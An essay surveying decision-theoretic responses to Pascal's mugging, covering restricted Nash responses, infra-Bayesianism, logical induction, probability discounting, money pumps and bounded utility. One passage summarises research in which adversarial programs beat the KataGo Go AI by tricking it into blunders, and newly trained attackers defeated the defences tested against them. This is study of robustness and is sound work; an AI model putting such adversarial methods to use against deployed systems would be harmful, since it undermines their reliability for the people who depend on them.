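If rock-paper-scissors is scored 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the value of the game is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who always chooses paper, so her exploitability is 1. If she instead chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability, she averages 0 against any opponent, so her exploitability is 0.

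The random player is perfectly safe, but she also averages 0 against someone who always chooses rock. She could win every round by switching to paper, but then an opponent who noticed could win every round with scissors. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, looked for a compromise between these extremes. Their player has a model of her opponent but doesn't fully trust it, so she supposes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise does whatever hurts her most. She then chooses the strategy that does best against that mixture, which they call a restricted Nash response. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), which uses the same method, describes the setup as a game that opens with a lottery to decide whether the opponent must follow the model or may play freely. Only the opponent sees the result.

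If the model is "always rock", the restricted Nash response depends on p as follows.

| Probability p that the model is right | Strategy | Average win against "always rock" | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | 1 |

No strategy with an exploitability of 1/3 or less wins more against "always rock" than the middle strategy, which wins 2/3. A player who tossed a weighted coin to decide between "always paper" and random play would have to accept an exploitability of 2/3 to win as much. Johanson and colleagues prove that, in general, a strategy can win more against the model than a restricted Nash response does only if it is more exploitable.

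They tested the idea on two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They recorded how seven poker programs played, usually over five million hands, and built a model of each. They then computed the best response to each model and played it against all seven programs and an eighth that played close to equilibrium. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, so a player who folds every hand loses 750. The best response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 from A60 but lost between 305 and 701 to each of the other seven programs. For the restricted Nash response, they chose p so that exploitability would be about 100. This strategy won 582 from A60 and never lost more than 45 to any program. The near-equilibrium program, which did not try to exploit its opponents, won only 93 from A60.

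A restricted Nash response maximises

p × u(s, model) + (1 − p) × (v − ex(s))

This amounts to taking the expected gain against the model and subtracting a penalty of (1 − p)/p for every unit of exploitability, which works in poker. If the player thinks there is a 75% chance that the model is right, the penalty is a third of a unit per unit of exploitability.

Measuring exploitability requires estimating what the best opponent could do, which is difficult in a game as large as Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. These programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by tricking it into blunders, and human experts could copy the method. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on hand-built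 positions from the attack, nine rounds of alternating training between attacker and defender, and a different type of neural network. Newly trained attackers beat all three. After the nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of its games to attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games against it, although it did worse when the defender had more time to search. An agent that penalised its policies only for known exploits could underestimate their exploitability just as badly.

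In all of these games, the most a player can win or lose is fixed in advance. A round of rock-paper-scissors is worth one point, and a game of Go is a win or a loss. The poker variant allows at most four raises per betting round, so the pot has a maximum size. A player can therefore use one value of p for every hand.

Bostrom's mugger sets no such maximum. In the running example, paying him has an expected value of 10^30 lives under the victim's model of the world, and the worst possible opponent is a liar who takes 0.001 lives' worth of money. A victim who followed the restricted Nash rule would refuse only if p were below about 10^-33, which would mean distrusting his model almost completely. For any fixed p above zero, the mugger could get him to pay by making a large enough offer.

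### Worst-case rules

If p is zero, the player ignores her model and considers only what the worst opponent could do. Decision theorists call this rule maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A related rule, minimax regret, means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given situation is the difference between its result and the best result available in that situation. Neither rule uses probabilities, so the mugger can't take advantage of a tiny one.

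The table applies both rules to the running example. The figures are in lives, and the mugger is either lying or honest.

| | If the victim pays | If the victim refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat: worst outcome | −0.001 | −10^50 | Pay |
| Offer: worst outcome | −0.001 | 0 | Refuse |
| Threat: largest regret | 0.001 | About 10^50 | Pay |
| Offer: largest regret | 0.001 | About 10^50 | Pay |

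Under maximin, Bostrom's Pascal keeps his wallet, because his worst outcome is losing it for nothing. But Yudkowsky's victim pays, because his worst possible opponent is a mugger who would carry out the threat. Refusing is therefore the exploitable policy by the game theorist's measure. A reputation for refusing wouldn't deter this opponent, who makes the threat regardless.

Maximin is also easier to exploit with threats than expected utility is. An expected utility maximiser with a credence of 10^-20 that the mugger will carry out his threat refuses to pay if he threatens fewer than 10^17 lives. An agent that follows maximin gives five dollars to anyone who threatens a single life, however unlikely he is to carry out the threat, because maximin ignores probabilities. Minimax regret has the same fault, and it also leaves an agent open to exploitation through improbable offers.

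Choosing at random protects a rock-paper-scissors player, but it gives the mugger's victim almost no protection. To minimise his largest regret, the victim would refuse with a probability of only about 10^-53, so he would almost certainly pay.

The verdicts depend heavily on which possibilities the agent includes. Suppose the victim also considers a stranger who will kill the 10^50 people whether or not he is paid. The worst outcome is now 10^50 deaths either way, and paying costs an additional five dollars, so maximin requires the victim to refuse. If the victim then adds a stranger who will kill 10^51 people unless paid, maximin again requires him to pay. An agent that considers every computable hypothesis would have no worst case, since there is always a worse one.

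Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a less extreme worst-case theory. The agent has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It evaluates each policy by its expected utility under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy, then chooses the policy with the highest result. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the theory to agents that learn from rewards.

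Using a set of distributions doesn't stop the mugger if utility is unbounded. Suppose the victim's distributions put the chance that the mugger is honest anywhere from 10^-30 to 10^-20. If the mugger makes a threat, refusing does worst under the distribution with the highest chance, where the expected loss is 10^30 lives, so the victim pays. If the mugger makes an offer, paying does worst under the distribution with the lowest chance, but its expected value is still 10^20 lives, so he pays again. He would refuse the offer only if one of his distributions put the chance below 10^-53.

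Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this because the standard theory assumes bounded utility, usually between 0 and 1. A low enough upper bound also protects an ordinary expected utility maximiser, so the protection comes from the bound rather than from planning for the worst case.

### Logical induction

Rupert himself suggested logical induction as a model. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) developed it for a different purpose, which was to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory can't do this, because it requires an agent to be at least as sure of every consequence of a belief as of the belief itself, including consequences the agent hasn't had time to work out.

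"Logical Induction" describes the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence in a formal language has a share that is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. An agent that gives a sentence a probability of 75% must buy and sell shares in that sentence at 75 cents. Every day a slow process proves a few more theorems, the agent publishes new prices, and traders place their orders.

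Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem is proved, each share is worth a dollar. From then on the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit, although he only risked a fixed sum. Garrabrant and colleagues generalise this into a definition. Each day, they value a trader's holdings in every possible world consistent with what the process has proved so far, and call these values his plausible net worths. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit.

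A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, where "efficiently computable" means that the time needed to work out the trades for day n grows no faster than some power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that is a logical inductor and prove that every logical inductor has many properties of good reasoning. For example, a logical inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular, very distant digit of pi is a 7, provided that no efficient method predicts such digits better. If it failed to learn a pattern, some trader could make unlimited money.

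This is the clearest case in which banning exploitation produces sensible behaviour, but it concerns beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm is "not a decision-making algorithm". Its treatment of exploitation also gives no protection from the mugger.

Each share pays at most one dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues also define expected values for quantities between 0 and 1, and note that the definition extends to any quantity with fixed limits. Nothing in the market corresponds to a payoff of 10^50 lives, let alone an unlimited one. An agent could price every sentence well and still hand over its wallet after multiplying one of those prices by 10^50.

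The market also doesn't force the agent to lower a price that is too high if no proof or observation ever refutes the claim. Suppose the agent prices "the mugger is honest" at one cent, which is far too much. A sceptical trader can sell shares for a cent each, but he owes a dollar per share in any world where the mugger is honest. As long as such worlds remain possible, his plausible net worth in them falls by 99 cents with every share he sells. It has no lower limit, so he isn't exploiting the market by the definition above, even if the mugger is lying. Traders can still profit from inconsistent prices for sentences that are never settled. If two such sentences cost 20 and 30 cents, and the process proves that at least one of them is true, a trader who bought both is certain to profit. But a consistent set of prices can include a high price for the mugger's claim.

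The prohibition on exploitation also stops the price from falling to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the agent's axioms don't disprove a sentence, the agent eventually settles on a probability above zero for it. They call this non-dogmatism, and their argument uses a trader who starts with one dollar. He buys one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on, halving the threshold each time. If the price fell towards zero, he would eventually own any number of shares, each possibly worth a dollar, for less than a dollar in total. He would then be exploiting the market, which the prohibition rules out.

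A second theorem gives a lower limit for the probability. If κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a sentence, and the axioms don't disprove that sentence, its final probability is at least

C × 2^-κ

for some positive constant C that is the same for every sentence. This is the Solomonoff prior's penalty for complexity again, and it causes the same trouble, because a few extra bits are enough to make the mugger's claim vastly larger.

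These theorems rule out a permanent leverage penalty for claims that the axioms can't disprove. Such a penalty would divide the probability of the mugger's claim by 3^^^^3, but the claim has a short description, so the lower limit on its probability is far above 1/3^^^^3 unless C is itself that small. Whatever C is, the mugger can name a number that is simple to describe but large enough to push the penalised probability below the limit. The trader who buys cheap shares would exploit an agent that kept the penalty for ever.

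It makes little difference that the mugger's claim is about the world rather than mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues let the language include symbols that the axioms don't mention, which can stand for future observations. The final probability of any finite series of observations is then at least a fixed fraction of its probability under a version of the Solomonoff prior. An agent that used these final probabilities to maximise unbounded utility would face the problem that Yudkowsky described in 2007.

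All of this holds only for the agent's probabilities in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so one could set every price to zero on day 23. If the mugger arrived that day, the agent would refuse him, but for no good reason. On another day, it might put the chance that he is honest at 90%. Both prices are compatible with the definition, which therefore doesn't settle what the agent should believe in any single encounter.

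### Testing promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) draws on logical induction to build a theory of decisions. Its agent faces an endless series of choices and observes a reward between 0 and 1 after each one. The agent has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward for choosing it. The agent also makes its own estimate of the reward it will get.

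Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent rational if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have evidence against it. The agent gathers this evidence by sometimes following the hypothesis's recommendation and recording the reward received minus the reward promised. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the sum of these differences falls without limit.

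They show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth, and before every choice it bids up to the reward it promises, but never more than its wealth. The highest bidder determines what the agent does, pays its bid, and receives the reward that follows. Hypotheses keep their wealth only if they deliver what they promise. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance every round, so the agent never stops testing it. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n.

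This works well against a mugger who keeps coming back. Suppose that keeping the money always earns a reward of 0.6, while one hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 for paying and the actual reward is always 0. Even if that hypothesis is first on the list, its allowances over the first million rounds total only about 14. Once the hypothesis that recommends keeping the money can afford to bid 0.6, the false one has to spend more than 0.6 for each win. The agent will therefore pay the mugger at most about two dozen times in a million rounds.

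Adding hypotheses doesn't change this result much, because the allowances for the entire list, however long, total only about 24 over the same period. The source of a hypothesis doesn't matter either. An AI that kept trying passcodes for the universe's control console, and kept seeing nothing happen, would try them less and less often.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if one option guarantees a minimum reward, and the agent can identify that option efficiently, the agent's average reward will in the limit be at least that high. They describe this as immunity to schemes for extracting money, and it holds even against an opponent who can predict the agent. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and a second option, which is worth 1 if the opponent predicts that the agent will take the first and 0 otherwise. The second option always looks better to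 an agent that expects to take the first, but choosing it yields nothing. The agent learns to take the guaranteed 0.5.

This guarantee is weaker than low exploitability in a zero-sum game. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when the agent plays a game repeatedly, its average payoff in the limit is at least as high as any fixed move can guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, every fixed move can lose every time, so the result doesn't rule out losing every round. Randomising would be safer, but they don't think rationality should require it.

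The theory allows the agent to pay a mugger who appears only once. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on only finitely many occasions, the agent doesn't have to test it or find a reason to reject it, and may follow it. To test a hypothesis, the agent also needs to observe the reward. Bostrom's Pascal would find out within a day whether he had received his happy days, but Yudkowsky's victim would never learn whether he had saved anyone outside the Matrix. Even after paying a thousand such muggers, the victim would have no more evidence about their honesty than at the start.

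The limit on rewards matters as well, because the guarantees of Oesterheld and colleagues are for rewards between 0 and 1. They don't cover larger rewards, even though a hypothesis can't bid more than its wealth and so can't win the auction just by promising a larger number. The running example can be rescaled to fit this range, with 10^50 lives counting as a reward of 1. Keeping five dollars is then worth 10^-53. If one mugger in 10^20 is honest, paying is worth 10^-20 on average.

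Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agent eventually earns at least the average reward of any option whose results are random in this way, as long as that average is easy to compute. In the long run the agent would learn to pay, and if honest muggers really were that common, it would be right to. But it would have to pay about 10^20 muggers before it could expect to meet an honest one, which would take about three trillion years at one payment a second.

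## 2019 to 2026: how refusing the mugger can itself be exploited

An agent can refuse the mugger without considering exploitation. It can put a limit on utility, ignore very small probabilities, or start with a very low probability that its actions could have such enormous effects. These remedies work equally well for an AI that invents its own passcodes, because they depend on the size and probability of a payoff, not on who suggested it. But they also change how the agent chooses when there is no mugger, and some of those changes let other people take its money.

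### The devil's tickets

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with someone who is dying and holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999^2, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a tenth of one per cent, so the expected number of years rises by a factor of 9.99. After an hour and 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

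Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value such tickets must have one of three unattractive features.

- Recklessness: the agent would give up any sure benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
- Timidity: a slight fall in probability is sometimes too much for any increase in the payoff to make up for.
- Intransitivity: the agent can think each ticket better than the one before without thinking the last better than the first.

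If a larger payoff can always make up for a slight fall in probability, a finite number of such falls leads from certainty to any probability above zero, with each ticket better than the one before it. If preferences are also transitive, this proves that the last ticket is better than the first, which is recklessness.

An expected utility maximiser is reckless exactly when its utility has no upper limit, so Bostrom's Pascal is reckless. To refuse the mugger without changing his probabilities, he has to become timid or intransitive.

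Intransitive preferences are the most obvious way to be open to a money pump. Suppose the ticket holder prefers each new ticket to the one before, but prefers his original ticket to the final one. The devil can take him through all 50,000 swaps, sell him back the original for a small fee, and start again. The dean does the same to the professor in Gustafsson's example, in fewer steps. An agent with no preference between the original ticket and the final one wouldn't pay to go back.

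Timidity has odd consequences, though it doesn't lead directly to a money pump. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle that gives a 0.1 probability of saving 1,000 lives. A timid agent might say that no number of lives saved with a probability of 0.099 would be better. Changing the raffle so that 99 wins in a hundred save 10,000 lives and the other saves 999 looks like a great improvement. A second change raises the usual result to 100,000 lives and lowers the bad one to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 0.099 probability of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. The timid agent has to say that at least one of these changes was not an improvement, although each multiplied the usual result by ten and lowered the unlikely bad one by only one life.

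### Ignoring small chances

One way to be timid is probability discounting, which treats probabilities below some threshold as zero. Nicolas Bernoulli suggested it in a letter of 1714. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that rational agents may discount in this way, and Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that they ought to. With any realistic threshold, the victim in the running example ignores his one chance in 10^20 and keeps his five dollars, however large the mugger's claim.

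A threshold needs a rule about what it applies to. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into a vast number of tiny chances, one for each way those years might go. An agent that described the outcomes in enough detail would ignore all of them. Their repair, which they call tail discounting, sets aside the very best and very worst outcomes, up to the threshold probability at each end, and uses them only to break ties. How finely the agent describes the outcomes then makes no difference.

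Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that an agent that ignores unlikely states is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a much worse one at the same small risk. An exploiter can take advantage of this indifference.

Suppose an agent ignores chances below 1 in 1,000. Someone offers it a dollar to accept a contract with a 1 in 2,000 chance of costing it 10,000 dollars. The expected loss is five dollars, but the agent ignores it and takes what looks like a free dollar. The same person offers 999 more contracts on the same terms, each depending on a separate event, and the agent accepts them all. It has collected 1,000 dollars and faces expected losses of 5,000. The chance of at least one loss is

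1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 39%

The agent has sold insurance for a fifth of the expected cost of providing it. The loss isn't certain, since the agent has a 61% chance of keeping its 1,000 dollars, and the other party doesn't have to lie to exploit it.

If the agent had considered all 1,000 contracts together, it would have refused them. The probabilities of one, two, three and four losses would all be above the threshold, and the expected loss it recognises would be about 4,990 dollars. Its verdict therefore depends on how it groups its choices. It would accept a bundle of two contracts, because the chance of any loss is just under 1 in 1,000, but it would refuse a bundle of three.

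In 2016, the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs raised a difficulty about repeated choices. According to *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022), Smith and Monton replied that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. This deals with the contracts and still lets the agent refuse the mugger, because the chance that even a million muggers include an honest one is far too small.

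The difficulty is deciding which choices are relevantly similar. An exploiter could offer one contract on a ship, another on a concert and a third on the weather. If the agent groups them because they all carry small risks, it may have to group everything it will ever do. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any procedure for telling harmful small chances from harmless ones either leads to reckless verdicts as bad as those discounting was meant to prevent, or gives the agent cyclic preferences like the professor's.

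### Kosonen's money pumps

Grouping similar choices doesn't help with the money pumps that Kosonen describes in her thesis and later in *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024). One exploits the jump in value at the threshold. To the agent above, a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a million dollars is worth 1,000 dollars, while a 999 in a million chance is worth nothing. It would pay hundreds of dollars to swap the lower chance for the higher, although the swap adds only one dollar of expected value.

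The exploiter could make the difference in probability as small as he liked and still charge the same price. Monton has considered softening the jump by partly discounting probabilities just above the threshold. Kosonen answers that a larger prize can offset the discount. But she thinks this pump is the less worrying of the two, because the agent gets a slightly better chance for its money.

In her other pump, the agent gets nothing. Suppose it has a free lottery ticket with a 3 in 2,000 chance of winning 10,000 dollars. It knows that if it wins, someone will offer to exchange the winnings for a coin toss that pays a million dollars on heads, and that it would accept because the toss has an expected value of 500,000 dollars. But before the draw, a plan to accept turns the ticket into a 3 in 4,000 chance of a million dollars. That probability is below the threshold, so the agent gives it no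 value. The agent would rather have the chance of 10,000 dollars, which it values at 15 dollars.

The agent therefore pays an exploiter a dollar to cancel the later offer. It could have had the same chance for free by keeping the ticket and turning down the coin toss, so the payment is a sure loss in the strict sense, leaving the agent a dollar poorer whatever happens.

The agent might object that turning the toss down was never a real possibility, because it knew it would accept. Kosonen replies that this misses the purpose of a money pump, which is to test a set of preferences. With different preferences, the agent would have kept the dollar.

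Another solution is for the agent to decide before the draw to refuse the coin toss, and then stick to that plan. This seems reasonable here, but Kosonen gives a version in which it isn't. Suppose there is one chance in 500 that the agent will have to choose between getting nothing and taking a gamble with a 49% chance of a disaster and a 51% chance of winning a cent. If the choice doesn't arise, the agent gets the cent anyway. Before the agent knows whether it will face the choice, a plan to gamble carries a 0.00098 chance of disaster, which it ignores, and a 0.00102 chance of the extra cent, which it counts. So it plans to gamble, and if it keeps to its plans, it will accept a 49% chance of disaster, however bad, for the sake of a cent.

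Kosonen also tests a rule very close to an exploitability penalty, which she calls "Avoid Exploitable Plans". It forbids the agent from choosing anything that would lead it to pay for a plan it could have kept for free. This stops the agent from paying a dollar to cancel the coin toss. But suppose the agent starts without the lottery ticket, and a dealer sells two versions of it. The one-dollar version comes with a later offer of a coin toss, and the two-dollar version doesn't. The agent foresees that it would accept the toss, which makes the one-dollar ticket worthless to it, so it pays two dollars. The rule allows this because the agent didn't have the ticket to begin with, even though the agent could have bought the one-dollar version and declined the toss.

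A stricter rule forbids the agent from paying more for a plan it could get for less. The dealer can get around this rule by slightly changing the odds on the expensive ticket, so that the two tickets differ in more than price. Each rule blocks a particular trick but doesn't change the preferences that made the trick possible.

### A sure loss for the agent who pays

Refusing the mugger by ignoring small chances can therefore lead to a sure loss. But an agent with unbounded utility, who pays the mugger, can also face a sure loss. That loss comes from prospects like the St. Petersburg game, which have infinite expected utility but only finite prizes, and not from the payment itself.

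Suppose the agent owns a blue ticket for one St. Petersburg game, and an exploiter owns a red ticket for another game with its own coin tosses. Suppose also that the agent prefers a ticket with a bonus to an identical ticket without one.

1. The exploiter offers the red ticket plus one unit of utility for the blue ticket. The games are the same, so the agent accepts.
2. The exploiter tosses the coins for the red ticket, and the agent wins some finite prize.
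3. The exploiter offers the blue ticket back in return for the prize, the extra unit and one unit more. The blue ticket still has infinite expected utility, so the agent accepts.

After only two trades, the agent has the ticket it started with and is one unit poorer, whatever the coins showed. Lehman and Kemeny proved that no finite set of bets can guarantee that a coherent agent loses, but their theorem covers only bets with finite stakes, and these tickets have no finite value.

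An agent that thinks ahead would refuse the red ticket at the start, but it can still be exploited if it already holds the red ticket. The exploiter announces that after the toss he will offer the blue ticket in exchange for the prize plus two units. The agent knows it will accept, whatever it has won, and end up with a blue ticket and two units less. It would rather keep the red ticket and lose only one unit, so it pays the exploiter one unit to withdraw his offer. As in Kosonen's lottery, it has paid for something it could have kept for free. It could resolve to keep whatever prize it won, but it would then have to turn down a ticket it values above any finite amount.

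The exploiter doesn't need unlimited wealth to run this scheme. He can print the tickets himself, because their expected utility is still infinite even if the agent gives them only one chance in 10^20 of being genuine.

The philosopher Vann McGee had already argued in *An Airtight Dutch Book* (1999) that utility should be bounded, because an infinite series of bets can exploit an agent whose utility is unbounded. The following series shows how such exploitation can work. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the entries are gains and losses in utility.

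| | Heads on toss 1 | Heads on toss 2 | Heads on toss 3 | Heads on toss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −1 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | 0 | −4 | +9 | 0 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | 0 | −10 | +21 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −22 |
| All bets in the series | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each bet has a positive expected utility. Bet 1's is ¼ (half of −1 plus a quarter of 3), and bet 2's is ⅛. But an agent that accepts the whole series loses one unit however long the game lasts. After any finite number of bets there is still a chance of a large win, so the loss becomes certain only with the complete series. The stakes also have to keep growing. If no prize could be worth more than 1,000 units, the agent would refuse the ninth bet, which would need a prize of 1,533.

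Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Isaacs reached a related result in *Infinite Prospects* (2021). According to Kosonen, it shows that agents with unbounded utility violate versions of the Independence axiom that cover infinitely many alternatives, which makes them vulnerable to money pumps. Under the ordinary version of Independence, if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when each is mixed with the same chance of any third prospect. Kosonen's lottery exploits a violation of this ordinary version.

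So non-exploitability is an argument for bounded utility, but it doesn't determine where the bound should be. A limit of 10^100 lives would give every St. Petersburg ticket a finite value and stop these pumps. But refusing the mugger in the running example requires a limit below about 10^17 lives, and avoiding sure losses is no reason to prefer the lower limit.

### What a low enough bound costs

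Suppose the agent values n lives at

u(n) = M × n / (M + n)

with M set at 10^15. This function never exceeds M, but it treats everyday numbers almost normally, so that eight billion lives are worth very nearly eight billion times as much as one. The mugger's 10^50 lives are worth just under 10^15. With a credence of 10^-20, paying him has an expected value of 10^-5, and the agent keeps its five dollars for the 0.001 lives they could save.

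This assumes the agent counts only the lives its choice affects. If it cares about the total number of good lives in the universe, distant lives can change its decision. Suppose there are already 10^20 happy lives in remote galaxies. The agent is then so close to the limit that saving another 0.001 lives adds only 10^-13 to total utility. The mugger's 10^50 lives would add 10^10, so his offer has an expected value of 10^-10, a thousand times as much, and the agent pays him.

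Other bounded functions avoid this result. With M × (1 − e^(−n/M)), distant lives reduce the values of the five dollars and the mugger's offer by the same factor, so the agent still refuses. But Beckstead and Thomas argue that every timid theory depends strangely on distant events in some case. For some arrangements of possible lives in another galaxy, which the agent's choice does not affect, it is not better under a timid theory to create a trillion times as many lives here with a trillion times the probability.

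An upper bound on utility protects Bostrom's Pascal, who is offered a reward, but Yudkowsky's victim, who is threatened, is protected only if utility also has a lower bound. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a lower bound, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. Kosonen shows that if someone thinks the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it, using a bounded utility function will sometimes require them to choose a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some.

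Being nearly sure that utility has a limit is not enough either. Many philosophers think that someone who is uncertain which theory of value is true should also weigh the theories by expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas argue that on this approach, an agent with any credence in a reckless theory must itself be reckless.

### A weaker principle of choice

The mugging relies on the claim that an agent must choose whatever has the highest expected utility. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes a weaker rule that forbids only choosing stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of payoff, it gives at least as high a probability of reaching that level, and for some level a higher one.

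A rule that only forbids dominated options looks far too weak. A 50% chance of saving three lives has a higher expected value than saving one life for certain, but it doesn't dominate, because it might save nobody. An agent following the rule could apparently refuse this gamble forever.

Tarsney found that uncertainty about the rest of the world changes this. If the agent cares about the total value in the universe, its payoff is the result of its choice plus a large background amount that it can't affect and doesn't know. Suppose the probability of the background amount falls off exponentially on both sides of a central value, shrinking by a factor of about 2.7 for every s lives. Once s is greater than about 2.1, the gamble is more likely than the sure life to reach any given total. The gamble then dominates, so the agent has to take it.

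The same calculation for the running example gives a very different threshold. Paying the mugger dominates only if s is at least the cost of paying divided by the probability that he is honest:

0.001 / 10^-20 = 10^17 lives

If the agent's uncertainty is on a smaller scale than that, it may refuse. If the claim is much larger than s, its size doesn't appear in the formula, so the mugger gains nothing by raising it. This fits Tarsney's general result that tiny probabilities of extreme payoffs make domination harder. Tarsney also thinks that long shots of this kind are optional, not irrational, which captures a common intuition. But an agent that is unsure whether the universe contains 10^20 lives or none could have an s above 10^17, and would then have to pay.

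A theory that permits either choice can also leave an agent open to exploitation. Neither keeping five dollars nor spending it on the mugger's promise dominates the other, so the agent may buy the promise. It may then sell the promise for four dollars, because neither the promise nor the four dollars dominates the other. These two permissible choices leave it a dollar poorer. Unlike the agent in Kosonen's lottery, it doesn't have to make them, and it can protect itself by remembering what it gave up and never accepting something plainly worse. An expected utility maximiser who had bought the promise wouldn't sell it for four dollars.

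### Extreme disbelief

An agent can also keep its utility function and decision rule but believe the mugger much less. Philosophers often call this response dogmatic. The agent adopts prior probabilities that fall at least as fast as the claimed payoff grows, and may give infinite payoffs a probability of exactly zero. Yudkowsky's leverage penalty has the same effect, but he supported it with an argument about how many people could be in a position to affect so many others, whereas the dogmatist is willing to adopt the prior without an argument.

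Critics can call this wishful thinking. Beliefs are supposed to come from evidence and then guide decisions, but the dogmatist rejects a belief because he dislikes the decision it leads to. The best defence compares dogmatism with Occam's razor. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. Someone who started out thinking that every sequence of 100 tosses was equally likely must still give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. To learn from experience, he has to assume in advance that some patterns are more likely than others, and he can't justify that assumption from experience without arguing in a circle. The dogmatist argues that if everyone needs one unproved assumption to learn, he may adopt another to act.

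The comparison makes dogmatism look less eccentric, but it doesn't establish how fast the prior should fall. An agent could learn under many different assumptions, including a preference for simplicity with one arbitrary exception. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, offered a less arbitrary version, which bases the prior on a person's experience of how much their actions usually achieve. If that experience gives a log-normal distribution, with one life as the typical effect and a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm, the probability of affecting at least 10^50 lives is below 10^-2,800, which is easily small enough to justify refusing the mugger. But experience of ordinary decisions seems a poor basis for such extreme confidence about events unlike any of them.

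Dogmatism compares well with the other remedies on exploitability. The agent's probabilities are coherent, so no finite set of ordinary bets can guarantee it a loss. If it gives zero probability to a genuine St. Petersburg ticket, it won't pay for one either. But this protection depends entirely on disbelief. If God vouches for the devil's tickets, so that the agent has to accept the stated probabilities, it will make all 50,000 swaps. The agent may also have to disregard evidence, not only strangers' claims. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports a distribution over the value of humanity's future whose expectation is undefined. If so, expected value alone never ranks one real-world option above another.

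### Will advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Several writers on AI have argued that advanced systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility, because any other behaviour would leave them open to a sure loss. Bales (2023) rejects this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, partly because it needs a money pump for each axiom of expected utility theory, and nobody has found one for Continuity. That axiom says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a large enough chance of A makes it worth risking C instead of accepting B.

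An agent that violates Continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, a penny to avoid a 1% risk, and so on for ever smaller risks. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation, since the agent does get something for its penny. He thinks a capable AI might behave this way if, for example, it gave infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. He also doubts that a swindler could easily profit by promising it infinite value for £100, because the AI would consider whether he was lying and whether the £100 could do more for the same goal elsewhere. Those considerations give the AI a reason to refuse this swindler, but not to keep the money for ordinary purposes.

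Bales's other reason is that complete immunity may not be worth having. A money pump can harm an agent only if someone knows the agent's preferences and is willing and able to exploit them. Successful institutions tolerate this risk. A three-member board that decides by majority vote has cyclic preferences if Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, yet companies still decide by majority vote. Immunity also takes effort and computing power that developers could use to improve the system in other ways. Bales concludes only that competition will push AI systems towards avoiding the kinds of exploitation they are likely to meet.

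He also observes that real exploiters seldom use money pumps. They rely on threats, economic power or, if they are fraudsters, false information. Pascal's mugger belongs with the fraudsters. An AI could satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory and still hand over its resources to the mugger, because he exploits its credence in his story.

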